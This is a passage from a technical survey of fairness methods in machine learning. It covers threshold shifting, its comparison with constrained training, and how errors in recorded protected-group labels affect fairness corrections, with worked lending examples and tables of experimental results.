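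### Eleven thousand models

The next few years brought many methods whose inventors reported beating threshold shifting. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two flaws in the comparisons produced much of this apparent progress. (Hardt is a co-author of the original method.)

One flaw in these comparisons is that researchers usually applied threshold shifting with a tolerance of zero, because the standard software offered no other setting, while the competing methods left some disparity in place. In the vendor example, raising the tolerance to 10 points would lower the error from 22% to 19.4%. Cruz and Hardt therefore extended the linear program to allow a tolerance. Each group gets its own point under its ROC curve, and the program keeps these points within the tolerance of one another on both axes.

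The other flaw is that the methods compared may use different underlying models. If one team shifts the thresholds of a logistic regression and another trains a stronger model under constraints, the second may get better results simply because its scores are more accurate. Cruz and Hardt address this with "unprocessing", which takes a model trained under fairness constraints, keeps its scores, and chooses the group thresholds that maximize accuracy. This shows how accurate decisions based on those scores can be when fairness is ignored, and it lets threshold shifting and constrained training be compared from the same starting point.

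They trained 11,000 models for 11 evaluation tasks drawn from six data sets. The main experiments used US census survey data to predict income, commuting time, health coverage, house moves and employment, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million people per task and four racial groups. For each task they did the following:

1. They trained 1,000 models, made up of 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. The fairness methods included exponentiated gradient and grid search.
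2. They unprocessed all 1,000 on a separate validation set and picked the single most accurate one.
3. They shifted that model's cut-offs to meet every tolerance, in steps of one percentage point.
4. They compared the results with the 1,000 original models on a test set.

At every tolerance, the shifted model matched or beat all the others, within 95% confidence intervals. In the main experiments, the model picked in step 2 always used gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. On two of the five census tasks, it used no fairness method. On two others, it was trained on data that had been processed to remove correlations with race, and on the last it came from grid search. So a fairness method sometimes helped by producing better scores, which the lender could then adjust in the ordinary way. Exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to fit as plain gradient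 boosting.

Cruz and Hardt think the counterexamples did not appear because gradient boosting comes close to the Bayes-optimal score on this kind of tabular data. That is plausible, but they tested only tabular data, and the result may not carry over to images or text, where models may be further from optimal. They also compared methods only on equalized odds and included only methods with usable public code.

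Shifting thresholds by group also requires knowing each person's correct group when the decision is made. A lender that isn't allowed to use the group, or doesn't know it, has to choose among the methods that performed worse.

### When shifting the cut-offs does harm

Shifting thresholds can increase the disparity on new people. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's threshold-shifting tool to eight evaluations in areas such as lending, criminal justice and education, mostly with two or three models each. The tool reduced the demographic parity disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5 points.

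The five failures at high disparity look like problems of measurement and fitting. Narla measured disparity as the gap between the highest and lowest groups, however small the groups were. One test set, on reoffending, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so a decision about one person could change the result substantially. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 test records turned four of the five failures into successes.

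The fifth was a random forest, a model that fits its own training records almost perfectly. Its scores are far more accurate on those records than on new people, so cut-offs fitted to the training records work badly for new people. Those cut-offs raised the disparity from 24 points to 36, while cut-offs fitted to held-out records reduced it to less than one point. A lender can avoid both problems by setting a minimum group size and fitting the cut-offs on records that were not used to train the model.

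The harm at low disparity is small, and the evidence for it is limited. The four cases come from two lending data sets, and one of the three increases was only from 1.8 to 1.9 points. The largest increase, from 0.9 to 3.1 points, was between types of business in a model predicting defaults on agricultural loans. Before the shift, that model predicted default for about 2% of every group, which left little room for a difference. Afterward it predicted default for 16% to 19% of each group, although only 5% of borrowers defaulted.

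The same thing happened with consumer loans. The model had flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. Shifting the cut-offs brought this ratio close to one, but it did so by raising the flagged share in every income band from under 4% to about 40%, twice the true default rate. An auditor who saw only the ratio would miss this increase.

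These jumps may come more from the tool's objective than from fairness. Narla set the tool to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on defaulters and on repayers, whereas the original models used the ordinary cut-off. Balanced accuracy gives rare defaults much more weight, which alone raises the number of people flagged. Narla acknowledges that separating the two effects would require an unconstrained model tuned for balanced accuracy, which the study lacks.

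### Other comparisons and combinations from 2026

*Where to Intervene*, the benchmark on privacy-protected synthetic records, favours threshold shifting and related post-processing. Across four data sets, post-processing gave more stable trade-offs than constrained training as the strength of the privacy protection varied. Equalized-odds post-processing was among the three most reliable methods tested. Exponentiated gradient produced more modest improvements, with accuracy close to that of the uncorrected model.

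Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, start from the opposite view, that plain shifting loses accuracy unnecessarily, but they want to keep its convenience. When a regulator changes the tolerance, a lender that shifts cut-offs only has to search for new ones, without the retraining that a training constraint would require. They prove that shifting after training gives a better fairness-accuracy trade-off when more people lie close to the decision boundary of the fairest classifier. They therefore train the model's internal features to bring people closer to that boundary, after which the lender shifts group cut-offs as usual. In their experiments, this consistently beat ordinary shifting and was competitive with constrained training.

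This seems to conflict with Cruz and Hardt's finding that ordinary shifting loses nothing. However, Sakata and Fukuchi use a different fairness criterion, demographic parity, and their base scores may also have been further from optimal. Unprocessing their models would show whether the gain comes from better scores.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, tested the two methods together. They trained a model under a constraint until the disparity fell below a set level, then adjusted its output probabilities to reduce the disparity further. On Brazilian school-exam data and US income data, with more than two possible outcomes, the combination sometimes did slightly better than either method alone, but usually its results fell between theirs.

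That gives a lender little reason to use both methods routinely, though it doesn't refute Woodworth and colleagues, whose two-step procedure protects against worst cases that these data sets may not contain. Unlike classical threshold shifting, both of Zhang and colleagues' methods are attribute-blind, and the second relies on an estimate of each person's group, so the experiment doesn't show how much group cut-offs based on correct records would have added.

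## Thresholds fitted on wrong records and applied with right ones

An employer that verifies each applicant's group may still have fitted its approval probabilities on faulty records. Awasthi and colleagues analyse threshold shifting in that case.

The model in their analysis outputs only yes or no for members of two groups. The employer solves the usual linear program for equalized odds, but uses counts by recorded group. Nobody knows the flip rates or tries to correct for them. The practical question is whether running the method on faulty records can increase the employer's disparity.

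### Two conditions

Awasthi and colleagues prove that it can't, as long as two conditions hold:

1. Among people with the same outcome and the same true group, the model's answer is independent of the recorded group. A repayer the model refuses is then no more likely to have a wrong record than a repayer from the same group whom it approves.
2. For each outcome, the two groups' flip rates add up to at most one, and neither rate equals one.

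The second condition is mild, since flip rates of 10% in one group and 80% in the other would satisfy it. If the rates add up to exactly one, the recorded group carries no information about the true group. If they add up to more than one, the lender would do better to swap the labels.

Under these conditions, neither the true positive disparity nor the false positive disparity rises. If a disparity was above zero and the flip rates add up to less than one, it falls. The theorem also limits how much can remain. Let α and β again be the shares of wrongly recorded people in recorded groups 1 and 0, now counted among people with one particular outcome. Then

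$$\text{remaining disparity}\le(\alpha+\beta)\times\text{original disparity}$$

By the scaling rule for random errors, the recorded disparity is (1 − α − β) times the true one. The largest disparity that can remain after the correction is therefore the difference between the true and recorded disparities.

### Why random errors lead to too little correction

The bound follows from a short calculation. For one outcome, let $h_1$ and $h_0$ be the shares of true groups 1 and 0 that get a yes from the model. Let $d_a=p_{1,a}-p_{0,a}$ be how much a yes changes the final chance of approval in group $a$.

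The lender's counts put group 1's rate at $h_1-\alpha(h_1-h_0)$, which is too low if $h_1$ is the larger. After the correction, group 1's true approval rate is therefore higher than the lender calculated, by $\alpha d_1(h_1-h_0)$. Group 0's is lower than calculated, by $\beta d_0(h_1-h_0)$. The program made the two calculated rates equal, so the true rates differ by

$$(\alpha d_1+\beta d_0)(h_1-h_0)$$

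Neither $d_1$ nor $d_0$ can exceed one, which gives the bound.

The vendor example, with its original disparities of 20 and 10 points and error of 17.5%, shows the size of the effect. Suppose the lender fits its probabilities on records that list a random share of each group as members of the other, then applies them to the true groups.

| Flip rate | True positive disparity | False positive disparity | Error |
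|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 22.0% |
| 20% | 7.3 | 3.7 | 20.4% |
| 40% | 15.5 | 7.8 | 18.5% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 17.5% |
| 60% | 23.3 | 11.6 | 18.4% |

At a flip rate of 20%, the lender measures disparities of 12 and 6 points, so it overrules about an eighth of group 1's yeses when it should overrule a fifth. At 50%, the vendor's answers look perfectly fair, and the lender leaves them unchanged. At 60%, which breaks the second condition, the disparities appear reversed, so the lender corrects in the wrong direction and makes both larger.

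Up to a flip rate of 50%, the lender also makes fewer errors as the records get worse, because it gives up less accuracy for fairness. Awasthi and colleagues proved that, in a special case like this example, fitting on faulty records never gives lower accuracy than fitting on correct ones. The four combinations of group and outcome must be equally common, every flip rate must be the same and at most one half, and the model must give positive predictions more often to people with the positive outcome than to others in their group.

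They first conjectured that this held much more generally, then found counterexamples. In one simulation, the error rose from 40% to 40.7% when 5% of the records were wrong. The result held in 16 of a further 20 simulated settings, but they did not choose these systematically, so the count is weak evidence of how often it fails in practice.

### A small error in the wrong place

Awasthi and colleagues also show that the guarantee can fail if either condition fails. Their counterexample for independence needs very few wrong records. If each group has 2,000 repayers, and a model approves 1,300 of them in group 0, 1,200 in group 1, and no defaulters, the true positive disparity is 5 points in favour of group 0.

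Now suppose that 105 of the 700 repayers refused in group 0 are recorded as group 1, and that every other record is correct. Group 0's recorded rate rises to 1,300 of 1,895, or 68.6%, and group 1's falls to 1,200 of 2,105, or 57.0%. The recorded disparity is almost 12 points. To remove it, the lender overrules about 17% of group 0's approvals, which lowers that group's true rate to 54%. Group 1's true rate is still 60%, so group 0 is now 6 points behind.

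In this case, the errors made the model look less fair than it was, so the lender corrected too much. Random errors lead a lender to correct too little, because they make a model look fairer than it is.

### Sex predicted from personality scores

The first test on real data used the Drug Consumption data set, which covers 1,885 people. Awasthi and colleagues predicted each person's sex from two personality scores, neuroticism and agreeableness, and were wrong for 40% of each sex. They used a small neural network to predict from other features whether the person had used a particular drug in the past decade. They trained both predictors on a third of the people, fitted the probabilities on another third, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 200 runs. Disparities are in percentage points.

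| | Uncorrected | Fitted on predicted sex | Fitted on true sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamines: true positive disparity | 8.5 | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| Amphetamines: false positive disparity | 10.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Amphetamines: error | 31.7% | 33.9% | 35.2% |
| Cannabis: true positive disparity | 9.2 | 9.1 | 4.1 |
| Cannabis: false positive disparity | 5.2 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Cannabis: error | 21.4% | 22.7% | 25.5% |

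The results for amphetamines fit the theory, but for cannabis the false positive disparity rose. Awasthi and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, and the last column supports their explanation, since the disparity rose even more when the thresholds were fitted on the true sex. Each third of the data contains only about 200 people who hadn't used cannabis. The theorem is about exact probabilities, and with a flip rate of 40% it guarantees a reduction of only about 20% in a disparity, which sampling error can easily outweigh.

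The full results, for 15 drugs, are weaker than these two suggest. For six of the less common drugs, both disparities almost disappeared, but only because the corrected rule predicted that hardly anyone was a user. About 10% of people had used crack, for instance, and the rule's error was 10.1%. The rule still made real distinctions for the other nine drugs, but one of the two disparities rose for five of them (cannabis, ecstasy, legal highs, LSD and mushrooms). The two disparities never rose together, and fitting on predicted sex never gave a higher error than fitting on true sex.

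### Four kinds of error on COMPAS and Adult

The second test used two larger data sets with correct groups, which Awasthi and colleagues corrupted on purpose. COMPAS has 6,150 people with scores from a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Adult has 9,768 people from US census data, with scores from a neural network that predicts income. They flipped the recorded group in four ways:

1. at random, with a fixed probability
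2. for everyone whose score was within a set distance of the 0.5 cut-off
3. at random, but only for people the model misclassified
4. for everyone who was both near the cut-off and misclassified

The first two kinds of error left independence nearly intact on both data sets, and the disparity grew gradually with the amount of error, as in the simulations. Errors tied to the score probably did little damage because people near the cut-off fall on both sides of it, so the wrong records affect both yes and no decisions.

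The third and fourth kinds clearly broke independence. Everyone misclassified got a yes if their outcome was negative and a no if it was positive, so for each outcome the wrong records all fall on one of the model's two answers. On Adult, the disparity rose sharply even at moderate levels of error.

The published rates for Adult show how this happens. Group 1 has only about 350 people with the negative outcome, and 140 of them are false positives. Group 0 has about 1,960, of whom 734 are false positives. Suppose a fifth of the people the model misclassifies, only 3% of the whole data set, have the wrong group on file. Group 1 then loses 28 false positives and gains 147. Its recorded false positive rate rises from 40% to 55%, while group 0's falls from 37% to 33%, so a disparity of 2 points appears to be 22.

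Solving the linear program with these figures gives a rule that turns about a third of group 0's noes into yeses. The true positive disparity falls from 7 points to about 3.5, but the false positive disparity rises from 2 points to 18.

Random errors did much less harm. In another simulation, Awasthi and colleagues repeatedly retrained a classifier, and people left if it was inaccurate for their group. Without correction, one group dwindled. Threshold shifting prevented this even when 45% of each group's records were wrong, or when 10% were wrong in one group and 80% in the other.

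### When independence is plausible

The amount of error therefore matters less than whose records are wrong. Independence is a reasonable assumption for clerical mistakes, deliberate randomisation, and crowdworkers whose mistakes depend only on the true group. It is also plausible if a group predictor and the model use unrelated features, but much less so if they share features or if people hide their group because they expect a refusal.

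Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, call the independence condition restrictive and give one example where it nearly holds and one where it fails. In the first, they used the names of 2,883 footballers to predict whether they were English or German, and their age and skill rating to predict whether they were highly paid. A quarter of the predicted nationalities were wrong, but the condition nearly held.

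The independence assumption clearly failed on Adult, where sex and income were predicted from largely the same features. Under independence, wrong records can only make a disparity look smaller, but six of the seven sex predictors overstated the true positive disparity. It was 11.5 points, and the estimate from one predictor was 20.5 points. All seven were right about 83% or 84% of the time, so the problem could not be detected from their accuracy. A lender that fitted its thresholds using the worst of them would probably overcorrect.

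Predicted groups can also make a disparity look smaller than it is. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, guessed the race of people in the COMPAS data from their last names. Models with a true disparity above 0.10 then appeared to have one of about 0.02, so threshold shifting would have little to correct. Assigning each person to their most probable group does not rule this out. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives counterexamples in which numerical predictions are fair between the most probable groups but unfair between the true ones.

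Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022) point out in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* that testing for independence requires data containing both the true group and the outcome, which many institutions lack. A small test value is also weak evidence of independence. Awasthi and colleagues measured how far the joint probabilities of answer and recorded group departed from independence. They took values of 0.03 to 0.043 on the drug data as a sign that the condition might nearly hold, but their own counterexample has a value of 0.034. The drug data samples are also small enough that chance alone could produce similar values.

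An employer that verifies each applicant's group is better placed than most to run the test, because it collects the necessary data as it learns how the people it hired perform. It can compare flip rates between people the model favoured and people it didn't, within each group and outcome. With enough of this data, it could instead refit the probabilities on correct records, although it still wouldn't know how rejected applicants would have performed.

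### What remains open

Awasthi and colleagues advise against running the method if the conditions probably fail. They leave several extensions open, including equal opportunity, more than two groups, and models that output a score. Equal opportunity looks straightforward, because the calculation above treats each outcome separately, so it already covers true positive rates. Most lenders have scores, but extending the method to them is harder because the fitting problem is no longer a linear program.

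The most important gap is that records can also be wrong at decision time. Bharti and colleagues address a version in which the lender only ever has a predicted group. They calculate the largest disparity consistent with the predictor's known error rates, without assuming independence, and choose the probabilities that minimize this worst case.

If the predictor's two kinds of mistake are equally common, equalizing the rates between predicted groups achieves this. Otherwise, it can increase the worst-case disparity. In a simulation with 4% of group labels wrong, all in the same direction, ordinary threshold shifting raised the worst-case false positive disparity above that of the uncorrected model. On chest X-rays, with sex predicted at 2.3% error, the paper's method cut the worst-case true positive disparity from about 10 points to 6. Ordinary threshold shifting left a smaller actual disparity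 there, but a hospital without the true records could not have known that.

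## Correcting training constraints when the error rates are known

Bharti and colleagues chose thresholds using a group predictor's known error rates. A lender that knows how often its records are wrong can also use those error rates during training, so that the constraint limits the disparity between the true groups, not just the recorded ones. Lamy and colleagues do this by tightening the constraint's tolerance. Celis and colleagues reconstruct each true group's rate from the recorded rates and constrain the reconstructed rates.

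Both corrections apply to attribute-blind classifiers and assume that errors in the group records are random. This means that within each true group, people with wrong records must have the same mix of features and outcomes as people with correct ones.

### Tightening the tolerance

By the scaling rule for random errors, the recorded disparity is (1 − α − β) times the true one, where α and β are again the shares of recorded groups 1 and 0 that truly belong to the other group. Write $r_1$ and $r_0$ for the true approval rates, and $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_0$ for the recorded ones. If α + β is less than one, then

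$$|r_1-r_0|\le\tau\iff|\hat r_1-\hat r_0|\le(1-\alpha-\beta)\,\tau$$

In the example where approval rates of 60% and 40% appear as 56% and 44%, α and β are both 0.2. A lender that wants to keep the true disparity within 5 points must set its tolerance at 3 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the true disparity could reach 8.3 points.

The lender can pass the smaller tolerance to any training method that accepts one, without identifying which records are wrong. With unlimited data, the correction does not reduce accuracy, because the tightened constraint allows exactly the classifiers that the original constraint would allow on correct records, and the error term depends only on features and outcomes.

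Dividing the recorded disparity by 0.6 also magnifies its sampling error, so the lender needs about 2.8 times as many records for the same precision. At a flip rate of 40% in equal-sized groups, it needs 25 times as many.

An easy mistake is to use the flip rates in place of α and β. With groups of 1,800 and 200 and a flip rate of 20%, α is 2.7% and β is 69%, so the right tolerance is 1.4 points. A lender that subtracted the two flip rates from 1 would set the tolerance at 3 points and allow a true disparity of up to 10.7 points.

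The reductions approach compares each group's rate with the overall rate, so the tolerance needs one more conversion. Lamy and colleagues show that the larger of the two groups' gaps from the overall rate equals the disparity times the larger group's share. The lender should therefore multiply its tightened tolerance by the larger recorded group's share to get the cap c. In the hand-worked example with a 20-point limit, c falls from 0.1 to 0.06 when 20% of the records are wrong. The best mixture is then the same as it would be with correct records, with a true gap of 20 points and an error of 13.3%.

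For equal opportunity, α and β count only people who would repay. If $b_1$ and $b_0$ are the shares of the true groups who would repay, the new α is

$$\alpha'=\frac{\alpha\,b_0}{(1-\alpha)\,b_1+\alpha\,b_0}$$

and β′ has the same form with the groups swapped. It is often simpler to estimate both directly from the repayers' records.

### Tests on true groups

Lamy and colleagues combined their correction with a modified reductions approach and measured the disparity between true groups. On COMPAS, they flipped the recorded race of a random 15% of people. The scaled tolerance kept the disparity close to the intended level, with slightly lower accuracy than training on correct records. Without the correction, the disparity was far above the tolerance. They also tried repairing individual records before training, which reduced accuracy much more.

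The results were similar on law-school data when 20% of one group was recorded as belonging to the other, with no errors in the other direction. This pattern of errors would be expected if minority students hid their group. Each result is an average of only three runs, so small differences mean little.

At the highest flip rates tested on Adult, which went up to 48%, the correction could no longer come close to the results on correct records. Even with groups of equal size, a 48% flip rate shrinks a 5-point tolerance to 0.2 points, which is less than the sampling error in a data set of Adult's size.

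A recent experiment suggests that the correction sometimes makes little difference. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) flipped the recorded sex in 20% of training records in samples from Adult and kept the test records correct. Over 100 runs, a new method based on measures of risk was not significantly fairer than Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint, which doesn't use the error rates. One likely reason is that random flips only multiply the covariance by one minus the sum of the flip rates, so a covariance of zero stays zero. The correction matters most to a lender that tolerates a sizeable disparity.

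### Recovering each group's rate

Celis and colleagues start from the flip rates themselves. In the 60/40 example, let $u_1$ and $u_0$ be the unknown numbers of approved applicants in the true groups. The lender's records show 560 approvals in one group and 440 in the other. Each recorded count is made up of 80% of one true group's approvals and 20% of the other's:

$$560=0.8\,u_1+0.2\,u_0,\qquad 440=0.2\,u_1+0.8\,u_0$$

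Solving the pair gives

$$u_1=\frac{0.8\cdot560-0.2\cdot440}{0.6}=600,\qquad u_0=\frac{0.8\cdot440-0.2\cdot560}{0.6}=400$$

Applying the same calculation to the recorded group sizes gives 1,000 people in each true group. This yields true approval rates of 60% and 40% without changing any individual record.

For any number of groups, put the flip rates in a matrix H, where $H_{ij}$ is the probability that a member of group i appears in the records as group j. Let $\hat u$ list the approvals in each recorded group and $\hat w$ the sizes of those groups. The estimated approval rate of true group i is then

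$$\Gamma_i=\frac{\big[(H^\top)^{-1}\hat u\big]_i}{\big[(H^\top)^{-1}\hat w\big]_i}$$

The inverse exists if each group's members are recorded correctly more than half the time. Celis and colleagues call limits on these estimated rates "denoised" constraints. During training, the software recalculates the $\Gamma_i$ for each candidate classifier.

This approach handles several groups, which a single scaling factor can't. Suppose a classifier approves 50% of groups 1 and 2 and 20% of group 3, and a fifth of the people recorded as group 2 truly belong to group 3. Group 2's recorded rate is then 44%, so it appears to be 6 points behind group 1 even though their true rates are equal. Multiplying that gap by a nonzero factor can't make it zero, but the matrix recovers each group's true rate.

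Celis and colleagues' method also handles criteria whose denominator depends on the classifier, such as the default rate among approved applicants. For that criterion, α would be the share of wrong records among approved people, which changes with each candidate classifier. In the 60/40 example, it is 80 of 560, or 14%, for recorded group 1. If the lender approved half of each group, it would be 20%. A lender can't set the tolerance before training with a factor that depends on the trained classifier. The method doesn't need such a factor because it estimates the numerator and denominator separately.

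Limits on the ratio between two groups' approval rates, such as the four-fifths rule, are easier to correct. With equal groups and a flip rate of 20%, a true ratio of 0.8 appears as 0.875 in the records, so a lender could require a recorded ratio of 0.875. Celis and colleagues give 0.69 for the same case and conclude that an uncorrected constraint might reject the best fair classifier. The 0.69 seems to be a slip, since their own formula gives 0.875. Random errors make the groups' recorded approval rates more similar, so an uncorrected limit is too lenient. In another of their examples, the groups make up one third and two thirds of the population, a third of each is recorded in the wrong group, and the classifier approves everyone in the larger group and nobody in the smaller one. The true ratio is zero, but the recorded ratio is 0.625.

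### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem compares the result with the best fair classifier, meaning the one with the lowest loss among those whose true ratio between the worst-off and best-off groups is at least q. It makes two assumptions:

1. The lender knows H exactly, and the errors are random.
2. The best fair classifier approves a reasonable number of people in every group. In each group, the people it approves make up at least a share m of the whole data set.

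The second assumption matters because a lender can't find a very small number of people among faulty records. If the best fair classifier approved only one member of group 0, the lender would have little chance of identifying that applicant.

The lender allows a small slack ε in the constraints. With high probability, the trained classifier then has a loss no higher than the best fair classifier's, and its true ratio is at least q − 3ε. The chance of failure is at most of the order of

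$$G\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2\varepsilon^2 n}{60000\,K^2}+V\ln\frac{50K}{m\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here G is the number of groups, n is the number of records, and V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. K measures how much the inverse of H magnifies errors and equals 1/0.6 in the 60/40 example.

The formula shows which factors make the problem harder, but it is useless for choosing a sample size. For a linear classifier with nine features, a flip rate of 20%, m = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the lender would need about 650 billion records before the bound guaranteed anything. The theorem also covers disparity only between the true groups in the training data, not among future applicants.

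The theorem also assumes that the lender finds the best solution, which is hard to guarantee because ratio constraints are usually non-convex. Celis and colleagues ran a general-purpose solver for 500 steps from a random starting point, a procedure that may end at a worse solution.

### The comparison on Adult and COMPAS

Celis and colleagues compared their method with several others on Adult and COMPAS over 50 repetitions. For comparisons between two groups, they flipped the recorded group for 30% of the records in one and 10% in the other. Their method trained an attribute-blind logistic regression. One of the other methods, from *Robust Optimization for Fairness*, reweights the data and, like the denoised constraint, uses the probability of each recorded group given the true one.

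The table gives their results for the false discovery rate, which for a lender is the default rate among approved applicants. Each cell shows accuracy, then the lowest group rate divided by the highest, so a ratio of 1 is perfectly fair by this measure.

| Method | Adult, sex | Adult, race | COMPAS, sex | COMPAS, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected limit on approval rates | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.76 / 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.58 / 0.73 |
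| Uncorrected limit on false positive rates | 0.76 / 0.54 | 0.76 / 0.35 | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.56 / 0.72 |
| Scaled tolerance, 1 point | 0.35 / 0 | 0.37 / 0 | 0.55 / 0.74 | – |
| Scaled tolerance, 10 points | 0.78 / 0.47 | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.64 / 0.83 | – |
| Threshold shifting | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.75 | – |
| Robust optimisation | 0.59 / 0.54 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.54 / 0.72 | 0.56 / 0.68 |
| Denoised constraint, target 0.7 | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.64 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.79 |
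| Denoised constraint, target 0.9 | 0.75 / 0.87 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.60 / 0.77 | 0.54 / 0.79 |

The denoised constraint was clearly the fairest on Adult, but it was the only method constraining this criterion. The others limited approval rates or false positive rates, so the table mainly shows that the denoised constraint can be applied where the others can't. On COMPAS by sex, the scaled tolerance of 10 points was fairer than either version of the denoised constraint and at least as accurate. The dashes mark a comparison with more than two groups, for which the scaled tolerance and threshold shifting have no results.

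The results were closer on the criteria that the competitors did target. For false positive rates on Adult, the best results of threshold shifting and the denoised constraint were within a standard deviation of each other. On COMPAS, with sex as the protected attribute, the unconstrained classifier was already fairly even across groups. With a target of 0.9, the denoised constraint on approval rates reached a ratio of about 0.86 at 63% accuracy. The scaled tolerance also reached high ratios when set at 1 or 4 points, but with only 55% or 58% accuracy. Celis and colleagues conclude that tightening the tolerance loses too much accuracy.

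The figures for Adult cast doubt on that conclusion. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a rule that predicts a low income for everyone satisfies demographic parity and is right about 75% of the time. Parity therefore doesn't require accuracy to fall to 35%. The more likely cause is a failure in fitting or in the choice of settings, especially since Lamy and colleagues saw only small losses in their own tests.

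Celis and colleagues also flipped groups in the test data, and scored fairness by the ratio of approval rates between recorded groups. For a blind classifier, this makes approval rates look more equal than they are. With equal groups and these flip rates, a recorded ratio of 0.86 corresponds to a true ratio of about 0.79, just below four fifths. A classifier that met the target of 0.9 between true groups would have scored about 0.94.

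The ranking of blind classifiers on approval rates should mostly hold, because a higher true ratio gives a higher recorded ratio. The comparison with threshold shifting is less reliable, because that method uses the recorded group to decide and so can equalize the recorded groups without equalizing the true ones. Lamy and colleagues' experiments are smaller but provide better evidence about true disparity.

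### Where the error rates come from

The most direct way to estimate the flip rates is to check the records. *Robust Optimization for Fairness* suggests using a small extra data set that contains both the true and the recorded group. If a lender checks 400 people from each group and finds 20% of the records wrong, each estimate has a margin of error of about 4 points. In the 60/40 example, an intended limit of 5 points would end up between 4.3 and 5.7, even if both estimates were off by that much in the same direction.

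In general, if the lender uses estimates $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\beta$, the limit it actually imposes on the true disparity is

$$\tau\,\frac{1-\hat\alpha-\hat\beta}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

Underestimating the error rates leaves too much disparity, and overestimating them reduces accuracy unnecessarily. A mistake in the estimate matters more when the records are worse. For example, if the groups are equal in size and 45% of the records are wrong, a lender that believes the figure is 40% will allow a disparity of 10 points instead of the intended 5.

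Experiments suggest that the assumed flip rate can be somewhat wrong when the true rate is moderate. On the law-school data, Lamy and colleagues varied the assumed rate around its true value of 20%, and disparity and accuracy stayed close to their values with correct records. Celis and colleagues flipped 30% of the records and aimed for a ratio of 0.9. They came closest when they assumed the right rate, and still reached about 0.8 when they assumed less than 15%. If they measured those ratios on recorded groups as well, the true ratios were probably lower.

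With several groups, some comparisons can be much less reliable than others. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) compared the incomes of four racial groups in Adult using only predicted probabilities of race, then checked the results against the true records. For the combination of group differences that the predictions captured best, the estimate was 0.034, close to the true 0.028, but the estimates for the other two combinations were far off. A flip matrix can cause similar errors if members of two groups are often recorded as each other, because its inverse then contains large numbers that magnify small mistakes.

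Some methods estimate the error rates from the faulty records alone, for example by training a model to predict the recorded group from the features. If some people's features show with certainty that they belong to group 1, and the model gives them an 80% chance of being recorded that way, the flip rate must be 20%. But if the clearest cases are only 90% certain to belong to group 1, the model's highest prediction will be 74%, and the lender will estimate the flip rate as 26%.

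Zhu and colleagues use three group predictors instead. Among approved applicants, three yes-or-no predictors produce eight patterns of outputs, which give seven independent frequencies. There are also seven unknowns (the true share of group 1 and two error rates for each predictor), so the lender can solve for all of them. Two predictors would give only three frequencies for five unknowns. The predictors can be weak, and on COMPAS an accuracy of 69% was enough. But their mistakes must be unrelated, and three predictors that all rely on an address would probably make the same mistakes.

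A more recent method, from *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025), also estimates the share of wrong records. It aims for scores that rank positive cases above negative ones equally well across groups. On three tabular data sets, it had the smallest disparities of the methods tested at every level of random error. For data sets used to detect deepfakes, it estimated an error rate of 2%, which is hard to check because nobody can verify the group of a generated face.

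### When errors depend on the features

Both corrections fail if wrong records are more common among people with certain features, and estimated groups often have this problem. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found, in linked voter and insurance records from North Carolina, that errors in race predicted from names and addresses varied with the racial make-up and economic conditions of the ZIP code. Both ZIP code characteristics are likely to be related to a lender's decisions.

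Sometimes the correction obviously fails. In the town where an auditor infers race from the neighbourhood, the true approval rates are 70% and 30%, but the recorded rates are 100% and zero. Correcting for the 30% error rate gives approval rates of 175% and −75%, which are impossible and so show that the errors aren't random.

More often the corrected rates will look reasonable. Take the 60/40 example again, with 20% of each group's records wrong. This time the 200 members of group 0 with wrong records hid their group because they expected a refusal, and the lender refused them all. The wrong records in group 1 are still random. The recorded rates are now 48% for group 1 and 52% for group 0, and the correction changes them to 47% and 53%. Group 0 appears to be almost 7 points ahead when it is 20 points behind. A lender that trained under either correction would push the classifier in the wrong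 direction, even though it knew both flip rates exactly.

Zhu and colleagues' version of the matrix can fix this because it allows a separate set of error rates for each decision. In this example, none of the approved members of group 0 have a wrong record, but a third of the refused members do. Using the rates for approved applicants recovers the correct 600 and 400 approvals.

That works well for auditing a finished classifier. It is harder to use in training, because each candidate classifier approves different people, so the error rates among those approved also differ. The lender would have to re-estimate these rates for every candidate, using a sample with both true and recorded groups that is large enough to support all the estimates. Lamy et al. and Celis et al. both leave feature-dependent errors to future work.

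## Constraints that hold for every error pattern within a bound

A lender may know roughly how many of its group records are wrong without knowing which ones. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues work out what fairness guarantees are possible from that estimate alone. They first bound the unfairness that can result when a lender simply trains on the recorded groups, then propose constraints meant to hold for the true groups whichever records are wrong.

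### How far the true groups can be from parity

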